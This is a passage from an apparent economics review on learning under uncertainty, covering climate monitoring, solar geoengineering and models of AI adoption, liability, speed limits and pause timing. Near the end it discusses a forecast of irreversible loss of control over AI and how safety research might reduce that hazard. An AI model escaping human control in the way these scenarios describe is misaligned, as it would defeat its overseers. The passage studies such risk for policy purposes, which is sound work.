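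The amount that Hwang and colleagues recommend spending is less informative because it mostly reflects a threshold they chose. Their planner initially invests about $340 billion a year, while the existing network cost about $450 million to run in 2005. They assume that she stops once measurement error falls below the threshold, which limits her first investment. A threshold ten times stricter raises the spending to $3.4 trillion, and one ten times looser lowers it to $34 billion. More monitoring is better supported by research they cite on a major Atlantic current, in which early warning of a change was worth tens of billions of dollars and the observing system cost tens of millions. Hwang and colleagues also assume a single true climate sensitivity and treat everything else as certain, and they acknowledge that fixing the true value exaggerates the effects of learning.

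Hwang and colleagues suggest that the method would work for any quantity a government can get better at monitoring, such as unemployment or the quality of education. It is harder to apply to AI harm, which has no agreed measure like the global temperature. Incomplete reporting probably also causes a larger share of the uncertainty about AI harm than faulty thermometers cause about climate, especially where developers control the relevant information. Money and reporting duties might then speed up learning more than they do in the climate model, although officials would first have to decide what to count. A government that chooses lighter rules because it expects to learn quickly should already be paying for that learning, since the lower tax in the model is right only if the planner has bought the instruments.

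### When a remedy hides the problem

Using a technology ought to be a good way to learn about it, but Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, describe a case in which use slows learning. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by releasing sulfur particles into the upper atmosphere. Their planner does not know how much of one year's warming persists into the next (β) or how well the particles work (φ). Once she has subtracted the known effects of greenhouse gases and the ocean, next year's temperature is

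H = βT − φFg + ε.

T is current warming, F is the forcing from greenhouse gases (in degrees), g is the amount of geoengineering and ε is weather. One unit of g is about five million tonnes of sulfur.

Kelly and colleagues identify two ways the particles affect learning, one of which they call the signal-strength effect. Persistent warming raises H and the particles lower it, so a moderate release brings H closer to zero, where it is harder to distinguish from weather. At the model's starting values, persistent warming contributes about 0.55°C and a unit of geoengineering removes about 0.05°C, which is less than the 0.08°C of natural variation in Hwang and colleagues' model. A very large release would outweigh the warming and cause cooling too strong to mistake for weather. More geoengineering speeds up learning about the particles only above 7.34 units, or about 37 million tonnes of sulfur.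 The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million.

The other is the noise-amplification effect. Without geoengineering, an unusually warm year could be due to the weather or to warming that persists more than the planner thought. With geoengineering, the particles may also have worked less well than she expected. This added uncertainty slows learning about the climate. More geoengineering speeds up that learning only above 114 units, far beyond any realistic programme.

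The threshold of 7.34 depends on the planner's starting beliefs. She thinks that if warming persists strongly, the particles probably work well too, a natural link if she judged both from the same temperature readings. In a year without geoengineering, she therefore learns something about the particles by learning about the warming, and a small release reduces what she learns this way. If the two beliefs were unconnected, the threshold would be zero, and she would learn about the particles even from a small release. The release would still make the climate harder to understand, so that finding is more robust than the finding that a small release reduces what she learns about the particles.

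The planner still uses some geoengineering, because its cooling is worth more than the lost information. Kelly and colleagues report that after the initial period, geoengineering offsets at most 4% of carbon dioxide's warming effect in the median of 10,000 simulations. At the start, it offsets 8.8%, because the planner is guarding against the worst cases. The offset reaches 14% when the planner comes to believe that the climate is very sensitive and the particles work well. These percentages treat the geoengineering variable g as the share offset, but the model's equation multiplies g by effectiveness, which the planner initially estimates at 0.092. Read literally, the equation implies an offset of about 0.3% rather than 4%.

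The same model casts some doubt on the value of emissions cuts as an experiment. Eliminating all emissions for a year, with a little geoengineering under way, reduces the planner's uncertainty about each unknown by less than 0.01%, because carbon dioxide has built up over centuries and one year makes little difference. A short restriction may therefore be expensive and yield almost no information. Van Wijnbergen and Willems' sceptic learns more because she asks a yes-or-no question and keeps the cut in place for about 15 years.

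Meier and Traeger (2023), in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, expect more learning from geoengineering than Kelly and colleagues do. They think researchers are unlikely to reduce the main uncertainties much before a large-scale test, but the policymaker in their model learns quickly from large-scale deployment. However, they assume that some of the uncertainty resolves quickly, whereas Kelly and colleagues calculate how fast a planner could learn from noisy temperature data. Kelly and colleagues also leave out laboratory work and local trials, so their result applies only to planet-wide use.

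AI safeguards can hide a hazard in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot with a filter against dangerous requests leads to ten harmful incidents a year. Without the filter, it might cause ten incidents or 100, and the yearly count doesn't show which. The difference matters greatly if someone removes the filter or finds a way around it. Effects can also cancel when attackers and defenders both use AI. The number of successful computer break-ins might stay flat while both sides become much more capable, and officials who watched only that number would conclude that little had changed.

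Unlike the planner, a developer can study the hazard separately from the remedy. She can switch off the filter in a laboratory to see what the system does, or run a pilot that varies the filter's strength between groups of users. The filter can also record every request it blocks, which shows how often people try to misuse the system, though not how often they succeed undetected. A safeguard therefore does not have to slow learning, as long as somebody keeps those records and the regulator can see them.

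## Economic models of AI adoption: laboratory learning and learning from deployment

The climate models address how far a government should limit an existing activity. Economic models of AI usually address how quickly a society should adopt a new technology when nobody knows how harmful it will be, so "delay" in these models means waiting to deploy. Their results depend heavily on whether evidence of harm arrives without deployment or only through it.

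### When evidence arrives with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which the paper calls a "disaster". Sectors using it then want to switch back, but some cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models after finding that they harm learning.

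If a disaster is coming, it arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched, so society learns as fast by abstaining as by adopting. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They put the initial probability of a disaster at 20% and its average arrival time, if there is one, at 20 years. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and by Bayes' rule the probability after t years is

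µ(t) = 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8).

This is 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. With some letters changed and the simplest assumption about productivity, the condition is

N − O > µaη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The yearly damage after a disaster is h times the new technology's output. The term µaη is the chance that a disaster comes this year and leaves the sector stuck, where a is the disaster's arrival rate and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The brackets contain a stuck sector's loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

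Sectors where the new technology would do the least damage adopt it first. Others follow as µ falls and the technology improves, so the best adoption path is gradual. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, h ranges from 1 to 5, η is 0.5, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

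| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology should enter its first sector after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but should then spread more slowly.

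### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

If a disaster would do damage worth twice a sector's output, a sector stuck with the new technology has a net loss each year equal to that technology's output. The loss grows as the technology improves, and its present value is 1/(ρ − g_N) times today's output, or about 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. Faster growth therefore makes the loss from getting stuck seven times as large, while switching this year instead of next still gains only one year's extra output. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the technology's value lies far in the future.

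This result requires the damage to grow with the technology's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) think that it would for AI, since better language makes disinformation more harmful. In their *Online Appendix*, they find that faster growth calls for faster adoption if the damage stays constant or is smaller than the technology's output. But they add that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

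The ranking also depends on the discount rate, because growth of 3.8% is only just below the chosen rate of 4%. At a discount rate of 5%, the same formula implies that the faster-growing technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower-growing one after about 36. Adoption is still gradual, but faster growth no longer delays its completion. The case for gradual adoption is therefore less sensitive to the discount rate than the claim that a more productive technology calls for more caution.

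### Why firms move too soon

A private firm weighs only the part of the damage it will bear, so it switches to AI earlier than it should. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that firms bear the square root of the social damage, so a firm that causes four units of damage bears two. Under this assumption, their formula implies that firms complete the switch about 13 years too early at 2.6% growth and about 19 years too early at 3.8%. Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that floods its platform with disinformation, so one of the most harmful uses could be among the first adopted.

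A tax on use can correct this if the government can set it sector by sector. For a firm that bears two units of damage out of four, the right tax at 2.6% growth starts at about 71% of the new technology's output and falls as a disaster becomes less likely. If the government can't vary the tax by sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting sectors with low potential damage choose freely and making the others wait until a set date. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", although it involves no supervised test, because learning in their model doesn't require one.

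The best tax is therefore highest at the start, when society knows least. Waiting to regulate gives a government no extra evidence, and in the meantime more sectors become exposed to getting stuck. The model supports delaying deployment in the riskier sectors, which in practice means regulating them early.

That conclusion depends on the government being able to estimate roughly how much damage each sector might suffer, and on the chance of a disaster being fixed at the start. A fixed chance means that a year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk as much when AI systems are weak as when they are strong. If each new generation of AI brought new dangers, the estimated risk would fall more slowly, and the best path of adoption would be slower still.

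### When evidence comes only from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, challenges the assumption that evidence arrives without deployment. In an earlier manuscript, Gans calls this assumption "lab learning", as if researchers could find the harm without releasing the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives over time for free, whereas a real laboratory needs funding, but neither requires anyone to use the technology.

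The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Each unit of use yields a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, which is greater than b. AI is harmful with probability µ. The second period counts for δ times as much as the first. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. If it is harmless, no sign of harm ever appears.

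Silence can therefore mean two things. AI may be harmful and undetected, with probability µ(1 − x), or harmless, with probability 1 − µ. The planner's posterior after a quiet first period is the first of these divided by their sum:

µ̃ = µ(1 − x) / [µ(1 − x) + (1 − µ)].

A period with no observed harm lowers the probability of harm from µ = 0.3 to about 0.18 if adoption x is one half, and to zero if adoption is full. If a laboratory finds harm with a fixed probability λ, the same formula holds with λ in place of x, and the planner cannot speed up learning by releasing more.

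### If the planner can withdraw the technology

Suppose first that the planner can end all use after discovering harm. Her expected payoff from adoption x is then

x(b − µd) + δ × max{0, b − µd + µx(d − b)}.

The first term is her expected payoff from the first period. If harm has appeared by the second period, she stops all use and gets nothing. Otherwise she chooses full use if it looks worthwhile. The term µx(d − b) is the value of learning, because µx is the chance of catching the harm and d − b is the loss she avoids by stopping.

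As x rises, the payoff follows a straight line that can only bend upwards, so its highest point is at one end and partial adoption is never best. If b is less than µd, a planner who cannot learn would keep AI out. One who learns from use should deploy fully as long as b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b is positive, or

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With a benefit of b = 1, damage of d = 4 if AI is unsafe, and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a planner who does not learn deploys only if µ, the probability that AI is unsafe, is below 0.25. Learning from deployment raises that threshold to about 0.39. At µ = 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but with probability 0.7 she finds that AI is safe and gains 1 in the second, worth 0.9 today. Full deployment is worth −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43 to her, while a planner who does not learn stays out and gets 0.

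Waiting for a laboratory is worth 0.9(0.9λ − 0.2), provided this is positive. This exceeds the 0.43 from deploying only if λ is above about 0.75. If the laboratory finds the harm half the time (λ = 0.5), waiting is worth about 0.23, roughly half the value of deploying. A planner could also combine laboratory work with a limited release. If the two detect harm independently, though, the best choice is still either full release or none, and it switches at the same value of λ.

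The 2024 manuscript has d − δb in the denominator of the deployment threshold, but the preceding step gives d + δb. In this example, the printed formula would raise the threshold from 0.39 to 0.61. Following it at µ = 0.5 would mean deploying with an expected payoff of −0.55.

### If the planner cannot withdraw it

Now suppose that adoption cannot be reversed, so use in the second period must be at least as high as in the first. When a quiet first period would lead her to adopt fully, the planner's payoff is

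(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The factor x(1 − x) explains the result. Harm comes to light with probability x, but the discovery helps only the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted. With no adoption there is everything to save and no evidence, and with full adoption the evidence is certain but comes too late. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x* = 1/2 + (b − µd) / [2δµ(d − b)],

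with x* capped at 1. The planner should also check that this beats staying out, because a pessimist who adopts nothing is guaranteed a payoff of zero.

With the same numbers, x* is about 0.69 at µ = 0.2, while a planner who could not learn would adopt fully. At µ = 0.27, x* is about 0.45, while that planner would not adopt at all. Above µ of about 0.286, even the best partial adoption has a negative payoff, so adoption drops from about 0.41 to zero. The manuscript's formula for x* doesn't follow from its statement of the planner's payoff. The formula gives 0.94 at µ = 0.2 and keeps adoption positive until µ reaches 0.33. Neither mistake reverses the direction of Gans's results, but both overstate how much risk a planner should take.

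| Probability of harm | Adoption without learning | With learning from use, reversible | With learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who cannot reverse adoption has a stronger reason to hold back if she can learn from a laboratory. At µ = 0.2, each unit of early adoption is worth 0.2 − 0.54λ, so she should not adopt early at all if λ is above about 0.37. Without a laboratory, she would choose an early adoption level of 0.69, because she could learn only from use.

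Gans summarises how learning changes first-period adoption from the level a planner who cannot learn would choose. He calls a planner optimistic if b exceeds µd, so that AI looks worthwhile on current beliefs, and pessimistic otherwise.

| Source of evidence | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from deployment | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
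| Laboratory learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

These entries describe whether learning makes an extra unit of early use more or less attractive. Often this does not change what the planner does. An optimist who can reverse adoption, for instance, would deploy fully with or without learning. In the example, learning from use speeds up reversible adoption only if µ is between 0.25 and 0.39, and irreversible adoption only if µ is between 0.25 and 0.286. It slows irreversible adoption if µ is between 0.15 and 0.25.

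This is narrower than the public presentation of the argument. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the article, reports that when only real-world use can reveal harm, "the precautionary argument is turned on its head". The summary also says that this reversed argument is weaker when a rollout is irreversible. But the precautionary argument still holds for an optimist who cannot undo adoption, so she should adopt less than she would without learning.

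### Missed harms and governments that do not act

Gans's planner is certain to discover harm under full deployment and then withdraws the system. Real governments can fail at either step. Let z be the chance that full deployment of a harmful system leads to its withdrawal, which requires somebody to notice the harm, trace it to AI and act. At µ = 0.3, full deployment is then worth 0.81z − 0.38, which is 0.43 when z is 1 but negative when z is below about 0.47.

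Waiting for laboratory results is better than deploying whenever λ is greater than z − 0.25. If a government would notice the harm 80% of the time and act on it 70% of the time, z is 0.56, so waiting is better even if the laboratory finds harm in only a third of cases. Waiting has this advantage because a planner who has waited needs to do nothing when the laboratory finds harm, whereas one who has deployed must withdraw a product people already use. The choice therefore depends as much on the government's ability to withdraw a product as on the quality of its evidence.

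The model also has no false alarms. If harmless AI appeared harmful 20% of the time, the planner would withdraw it in those cases, and the value of full deployment would fall from 0.43 to about 0.30. False alarms are likely where the suspected harm has many other causes. For example, a rise in student cheating or unemployment might coincide with the spread of AI without resulting from it.

### How harm and evidence grow with use

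In the model, both the damage and the chance of seeing it rise in proportion to use, so a planner who can reverse adoption never chooses a partial release. If first-period damage instead rose with the square of use, perhaps because the first users were in the safest settings, the best release at µ = 0.3 would be about three-quarters of the full size and worth 0.50. A small launch would then do less damage relative to the chance of learning from it. But if a single user could cause a catastrophe, for example by using AI to make a biological weapon, a small release would not be proportionately safer, and the first evidence from use might be the catastrophe itself.

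Evidence may arrive much faster than use grows. If a product harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the planner recognises that the product caused the harm, a trial this small is worth about 0.59 in the example, more than full deployment. Recognising this may require a comparison group, since one depressed chatbot user does not show that the chatbot caused the depression. Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) similarly calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them.

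Other harms appear only when a large share of the population uses a technology. Generative AI may make it harder for teachers to assess students and weaken students' motivation, but it may also offer new ways to learn, and it could take years to see which effects are larger. Gans argues that a laboratory can find direct effects like a faulty medical recommendation, but not the effects of everyone adjusting to the technology. Job losses and disinformation are probably also harms of this kind. Small trials are a poor substitute for deployment in studying these harms, which are also among the hardest to reverse because people and institutions have already adapted. Gans's case for faster adoption therefore tends to be weakest for the harms that most need to be studied through deployment.

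### A longer future

Because the model has only two periods, the second must represent the whole future. If the second period is given nine times the weight of the first, instead of 0.9 times, and adoption is reversible, the planner should deploy fully up to µ of about 0.77, compared with 0.39 before, because one bad period matters little next to many good ones. If adoption is irreversible, the cutoff rises only from 0.286 to about 0.30, because a longer future also means living with the damage for longer. At µ = 0.2, the optimal level of irreversible adoption falls from 0.69 to 0.52.

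Gans suggests that in a model with more periods, a pessimistic planner might start with a little adoption and expand it over several rounds if no harm appeared. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also adopts gradually, but she starts small because she can learn without deploying, whereas Gans's planner has to deploy something in order to learn.

Both models have one planner for the whole world. A single country can watch what happens elsewhere, so it learns whether or not it deploys AI itself, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Gans notes that such spillovers usually result in too little learning. But companies are now deploying AI widely for their own reasons, so a country that holds back a particular use may lose little evidence, provided other countries are in similar circumstances and publish what they find.

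### What Gans's model implies for waiting to regulate

If only use reveals harm, a ban prevents people from gathering evidence, an effect that Acemoglu and Lensman leave out. Gans's model therefore supports delaying a ban when harm is uncertain, laboratories cannot reliably find it, and the government could later withdraw the AI. But the model compares levels of use and does not consider whether a government should leave AI unregulated while people use it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a rule between a ban and no regulation, in which a regulator can require a test before full release.

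Many rules would make learning from deployment more useful. At µ = 0.3 and z = 0.5, full deployment is worth only about 0.03. A reporting duty and a power to order withdrawal that together raised z to 0.8 would increase this to about 0.27. The same model therefore gives a government that expects to learn from deployment a reason to adopt these particular rules before deployment begins, since harm that nobody records in the first period cannot inform decisions in the second.

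Making deployment easier to reverse has a similar effect. Gans recommends public support for several different AI designs, including ones that are not commercially dominant, so that a regulator who finds the leading design harmful has something to switch to. He warns of what happened in nuclear power, where military priorities shaped the early choice of reactors and the industry then found it hard to move to designs that might have been safer or more efficient.

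Governments can also limit the damage itself, for instance by investing in cybersecurity or retraining workers. This makes deployment safer but reduces the value of learning. If d falls from 4 to 2 in the example, full deployment is worth 1.03 with learning from use and 0.76 without, so learning adds 0.27 instead of 0.43. A government that has prepared well for harm thus has less reason to rush adoption to gain information and more reason to adopt for the ordinary benefits, which in this example would justify deployment even without learning.

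## Models in which developers know more than regulators

In Gans's model, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, a planner decides how far AI spreads. In practice, a developer makes that decision, sees the first test results and bears only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's firms also bore only part of the harm, but they agreed with the government about how likely it was. If developers hold different beliefs or better information, a regulator cannot correct their choices just by charging them for the damage.

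### Charging developers for harm

Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer who sells an AI system over two periods to a population that suffers its side effects, such as fraud or political polarisation. In the first period the developer can sell to a limited group, which they call beta testing. Testing on a larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, and everyone sees the result. In the second period the developer sells to everybody or withdraws the system.

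The developer suffers the side effects only as one member of the population, so without regulation it sells some systems that do more harm than good. It is also more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic. The developer has no other private information, such as hidden test results.

The standard economic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. A government can collect it after the harm occurs, much as courts impose liability, or in advance, based on the harm it expects. Each approach falls short in the following invented example. A developer sells an AI system that each user values at 1 per period, and collects all of that value as the price. If the system is harmful, each user also causes harm of 4 to other people. Society puts the probability that the system is harmful at 0.4, and the developer puts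 it at 0.1. Selling to a share x of the population has a probability √x of revealing whether the system is harmful. The second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first.

Under liability for realised harm, the developer expects to pay 0.4 per user and earn 1, so it sells to everyone at once. Society expects to lose 0.6 per user in that period. If the developer and society agreed on the probability of harm, the same charge would lead the developer to the best choice.

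Charging the developer for expected harm, which the regulator estimates at 1.6 per user, works better. The developer then loses 0.6 on each first-period user, the same as society's expected loss, and later sells only if the test has shown that the system is safe. But it still tests on too many people, because it is too confident that the test will go well. Its expected payoff is −0.6x + 0.9p√x, where x is the share of the population in the test and p is the probability that the system is safe. This is highest when √x = 0.75p, so the developer, with a p of 0.9, tests on 46% of the population, when society's p of 0.6 implies a test on 20%.

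| Rule | Share of the population using the system in period one | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | −1.14 |
| Developer pays for harm that occurs | 100% | −0.06 |
| Developer pays for expected harm | 46% | 0.09 |
| Regulator limits the test, then decides on wider sale | 20% | 0.12 |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that the only way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". In this model, a developer can sincerely believe that and still test on too many people. The problem disappears if a small test is enough to settle the question. For example, if testing on 1% of the population were enough, the developer and society would both choose a test of exactly that size.

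In theory the regulator could raise the charge for optimistic developers until they made the right choice. But it would have to ask them what they believe, and each would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Limited liability makes this worse because the developer can never pay more than it earns. The charge of 1.6 then shrinks to 1, the test costs the developer almost nothing, and it releases the system to everyone.

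### A limited test, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues favour a two-stage rule. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator lets the developer sell to everyone immediately. Otherwise it sets a maximum size for the test. Once the results are public, it either permits wider sale or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator can set the limit without knowing what the developer believes. It calculates the best test size from society's beliefs, and any developer who is at least as optimistic as society wants a test at least that large, so all of these developers sell exactly up to the limit. A single tax rate cannot make them all choose that size, because developers with different beliefs respond to it differently.

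Whether this rule is better than liability depends on whether society's or the developer's estimate of the probability of harm is right. Guerreiro and colleagues define the best outcome by society's beliefs. If the developer in the example is correct that the probability of harm is only 0.1, immediate release to everyone is worth 1.41 and the limited test is worth 0.49. A government may reasonably prefer liability if it thinks developers understand their systems better than it does, but it should prefer the limit if it suspects them of wishful thinking.

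Under the two-stage rule, a developer whose private tests had already revealed the harm would still sell up to the limit, because it collects the price and bears almost none of the damage. The public test in the example would then miss the problem more than half the time. To avoid this, a regulator needs the developer's own results, which the rule does not require the developer to share.

The default after an inconclusive test matters as much as the size of the test. In the example, a 20% test reveals nothing with probability 0.55, in which case the regulator doesn't change its estimate and refuses wider sale. If the developer could instead go ahead unless the regulator had proved harm, the value of the rule would fall from 0.12 to −0.18. Requiring approval before wider release therefore protects the public better here than a power to withdraw a product once the evidence is in. The power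 to withdraw would be better for a system that looked beneficial on current beliefs, because refusing it for lack of evidence would waste its benefits.

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study firms that understand a technology's effects better than their regulator does. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the paper finds that more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from firms, so the regulator becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations. Several AI companies compete closely, so this finding is a reason to prefer tests whose results outsiders can check over the companies' own assurances.

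### A speed limit

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can undo a release and that evidence comes only from use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its developer increases the scale of a technology over many periods and can never reduce it. Evidence comes from both scaling up and the passage of time, and the two can interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years. Greater scale benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad, but the developer gives more weight to the gains, or less to the harm, than society does. The developer also sees all the public evidence and may have private evidence.

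Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit", a maximum scale for each period. The developer pays nothing within the limit and a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only the public evidence, so the limit changes as that evidence comes in.

Suppose, as an invented example, that deploying a technology at full scale is worth 1 per period to society if the technology is good and −2 if it is bad, with a 30% chance that it is bad. There are two periods, and payoffs in the second are multiplied by 0.9. The technology can be deployed at zero, one-tenth or full scale.

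| Public evidence by period two | Full scale now | One-tenth now | Nothing now | Limit in period one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Full |
| Arrives with 50% probability at any scale | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.36 | Zero |
| Arrives with 50% probability, but only if the technology is in use | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.09 | One-tenth |

The technology looks worthwhile on current beliefs in all three rows. The best limit depends on whether more evidence will arrive and whether getting it requires using the technology. This combines Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting with Gans's case for deploying.

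### Why the limit works without the developer's information

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1, the regulator does not know what the developer has learned privately or exactly how much it discounts harm. Among all rules that depend on the technology's path and the public evidence, including taxes, the speed limit gives society the highest worst-case payoff over these two unknowns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo first consider a developer that knows only the public evidence. In that case, no rule can do better than letting the regulator choose the scale, so no rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own best choice would achieve. They then show that society never does worse than this under the speed limit, because the developer can only choose to go slower than the limit.

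The example shows why going more slowly helps. Suppose the developer also gains 1 from a good technology but loses only 1 from a bad one. In a single period, it holds back only if it thinks the probability of danger is above one-half, while society would want it to hold back above one-third. So whenever the developer stops, society would want it to stop. If its private tests move the probability from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.6, it goes ahead at 0.2 and stops at 0.6, which raises society's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.3. If the tests instead move the probability to 0.2 or 0.4, the developer goes ahead in both cases, and society's expected payoff stays at 0.1.

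Theorem 2 shows that if scale can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that has this worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. At every date, the limit is the scale the regulator would choose on the current evidence, so choosing again would give the same result. By contrast, a regulator who had set a fixed timetable for expansion would be tempted to break it when bad news arrived.

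Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the start. For example, a regulator could charge developers less as they approach the limit. But that would encourage a developer with private doubts to keep expanding, so the regulator would later do better to flatten the charges so that the developer felt free to stop. Such a rule works only if the regulator commits to not changing it, even for the better. This matters for AI policy because a new government can rarely be held to the last one's promises.

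The limit is too strict when the developer's private information is favorable. If the public probability of danger were 0.4, society would expect to lose from full scale, and the limit would be zero even if the developer had convincing evidence of safety. The developer would then have a reason to publish that evidence, but not to publish bad results, which would lower its limit.

The regulator also needs its own information. Above all, it must measure scale, because the penalty depends on it. A company can count the users of a system that runs on its own servers, but once a model's weights are public, nobody can count the copies. If the danger comes from development, the right measure might be computing power or a model's abilities, which can differ from each other and from the number of users. The regulator must also know how much society would gain or lose at each scale and how public evidence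 is likely to arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### Whether to pause early or late

A speed limit can also buy time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if the danger can fade as researchers and governments work on it. How much that time is worth depends on what the research achieves, which is the subject of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. (Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and a different person from Joshua Gans.)

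In Gan's model, an AI company divides its growing computing power between serving customers, research that makes its AI models stronger, and safety research. Some danger comes from running the current AI model and some from each step to a stronger one, so a pause removes only the second kind. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger of every later AI model. The company has no private information and follows whatever rule the regulator sets, but nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

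The numbers come from an 18-month scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, it has a 75% probability of ending in an irreversible loss of control. Gan treats these figures as judgments, not as estimates. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10% for such outcomes, but the best date for a pause does not depend on the overall level of danger.

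A short pause is worth taking if

mA > w.

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month of research, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model. At the start m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause prevents about 0.12 of hazard and adds only 0.002. Later, the current model is more dangerous and less hazard is left to prevent, so after about month 16 a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes catastrophe more likely.

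This favours an early pause, but there are two reasons to wait. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn about one model may be less useful for the next. For instance, a method for detecting deception in today's systems might fail on a system that reasons differently. In Gan's scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving the company's research computing power to safety produces enough knowledge to divide later hazards by about nine. If half of that knowledge no longer applies to the final model, the final model's hazard falls only by a factor of about three.

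Gan derives an exact condition for choosing between two dates for a pause. The later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives afterwards exceeds the protection lost in the meantime plus any increase in hazard during the pause. The table applies this condition to a 12-month pause.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
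|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting has a noticeable advantage only when both reasons apply, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points more than pausing immediately. Pausing at all lowers it by at least 44 points. Waiting helps more if development is slower. When Gan stretches the scenario to 36 months and both reasons apply, the best time to start the pause moves to month 26, which lowers the risk by about six points more than an immediate pause.

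A ceiling on the monthly hazard can narrow the choice of dates further. When both reasons apply and the ceiling is 0.15, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 works. An earlier pause ends before researchers know enough to protect the final models, and a later one starts after the hazard has passed the ceiling. With the scenario's own ceiling of about 0.05, no start date works.

All of this depends on safety research being productive. If it yielded nothing, rules that limited computing power for research enough to slow development by a year would raise the risk from 75% to about 80%, because the company would run dangerous models for longer. This follows partly from Gan's assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has no such endpoint, so keeping the technology at a smaller scale always reduces the harm it would do if it were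 bad.

The loss of old knowledge also weakens the argument for waiting to regulate. In the earlier example, the rule costs 40 and waiting costs 50 − 20q, where q is the chance that evidence arrives. If k is the chance that evidence about this period's AI still applies to the next period's, waiting costs 50 − 20kq and is better only if kq exceeds 0.5. With k at 0.7, q must be above 0.71. With k below 0.5, waiting is worse even if evidence is certain to arrive. Gan's figure of one-half is only an illustration, and nobody has measured k. It is probably higher for harms that depend mainly on how people behave, such as overreliance on chatbots, than for dangers that arise from new abilities.

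### What the regulator must be able to measure

The three models disagree about who lacks information, and the rule each one supports requires the regulator to observe something different.

| Model | What is unknown, and to whom | Source of evidence | Rule it supports | What the regulator must measure |
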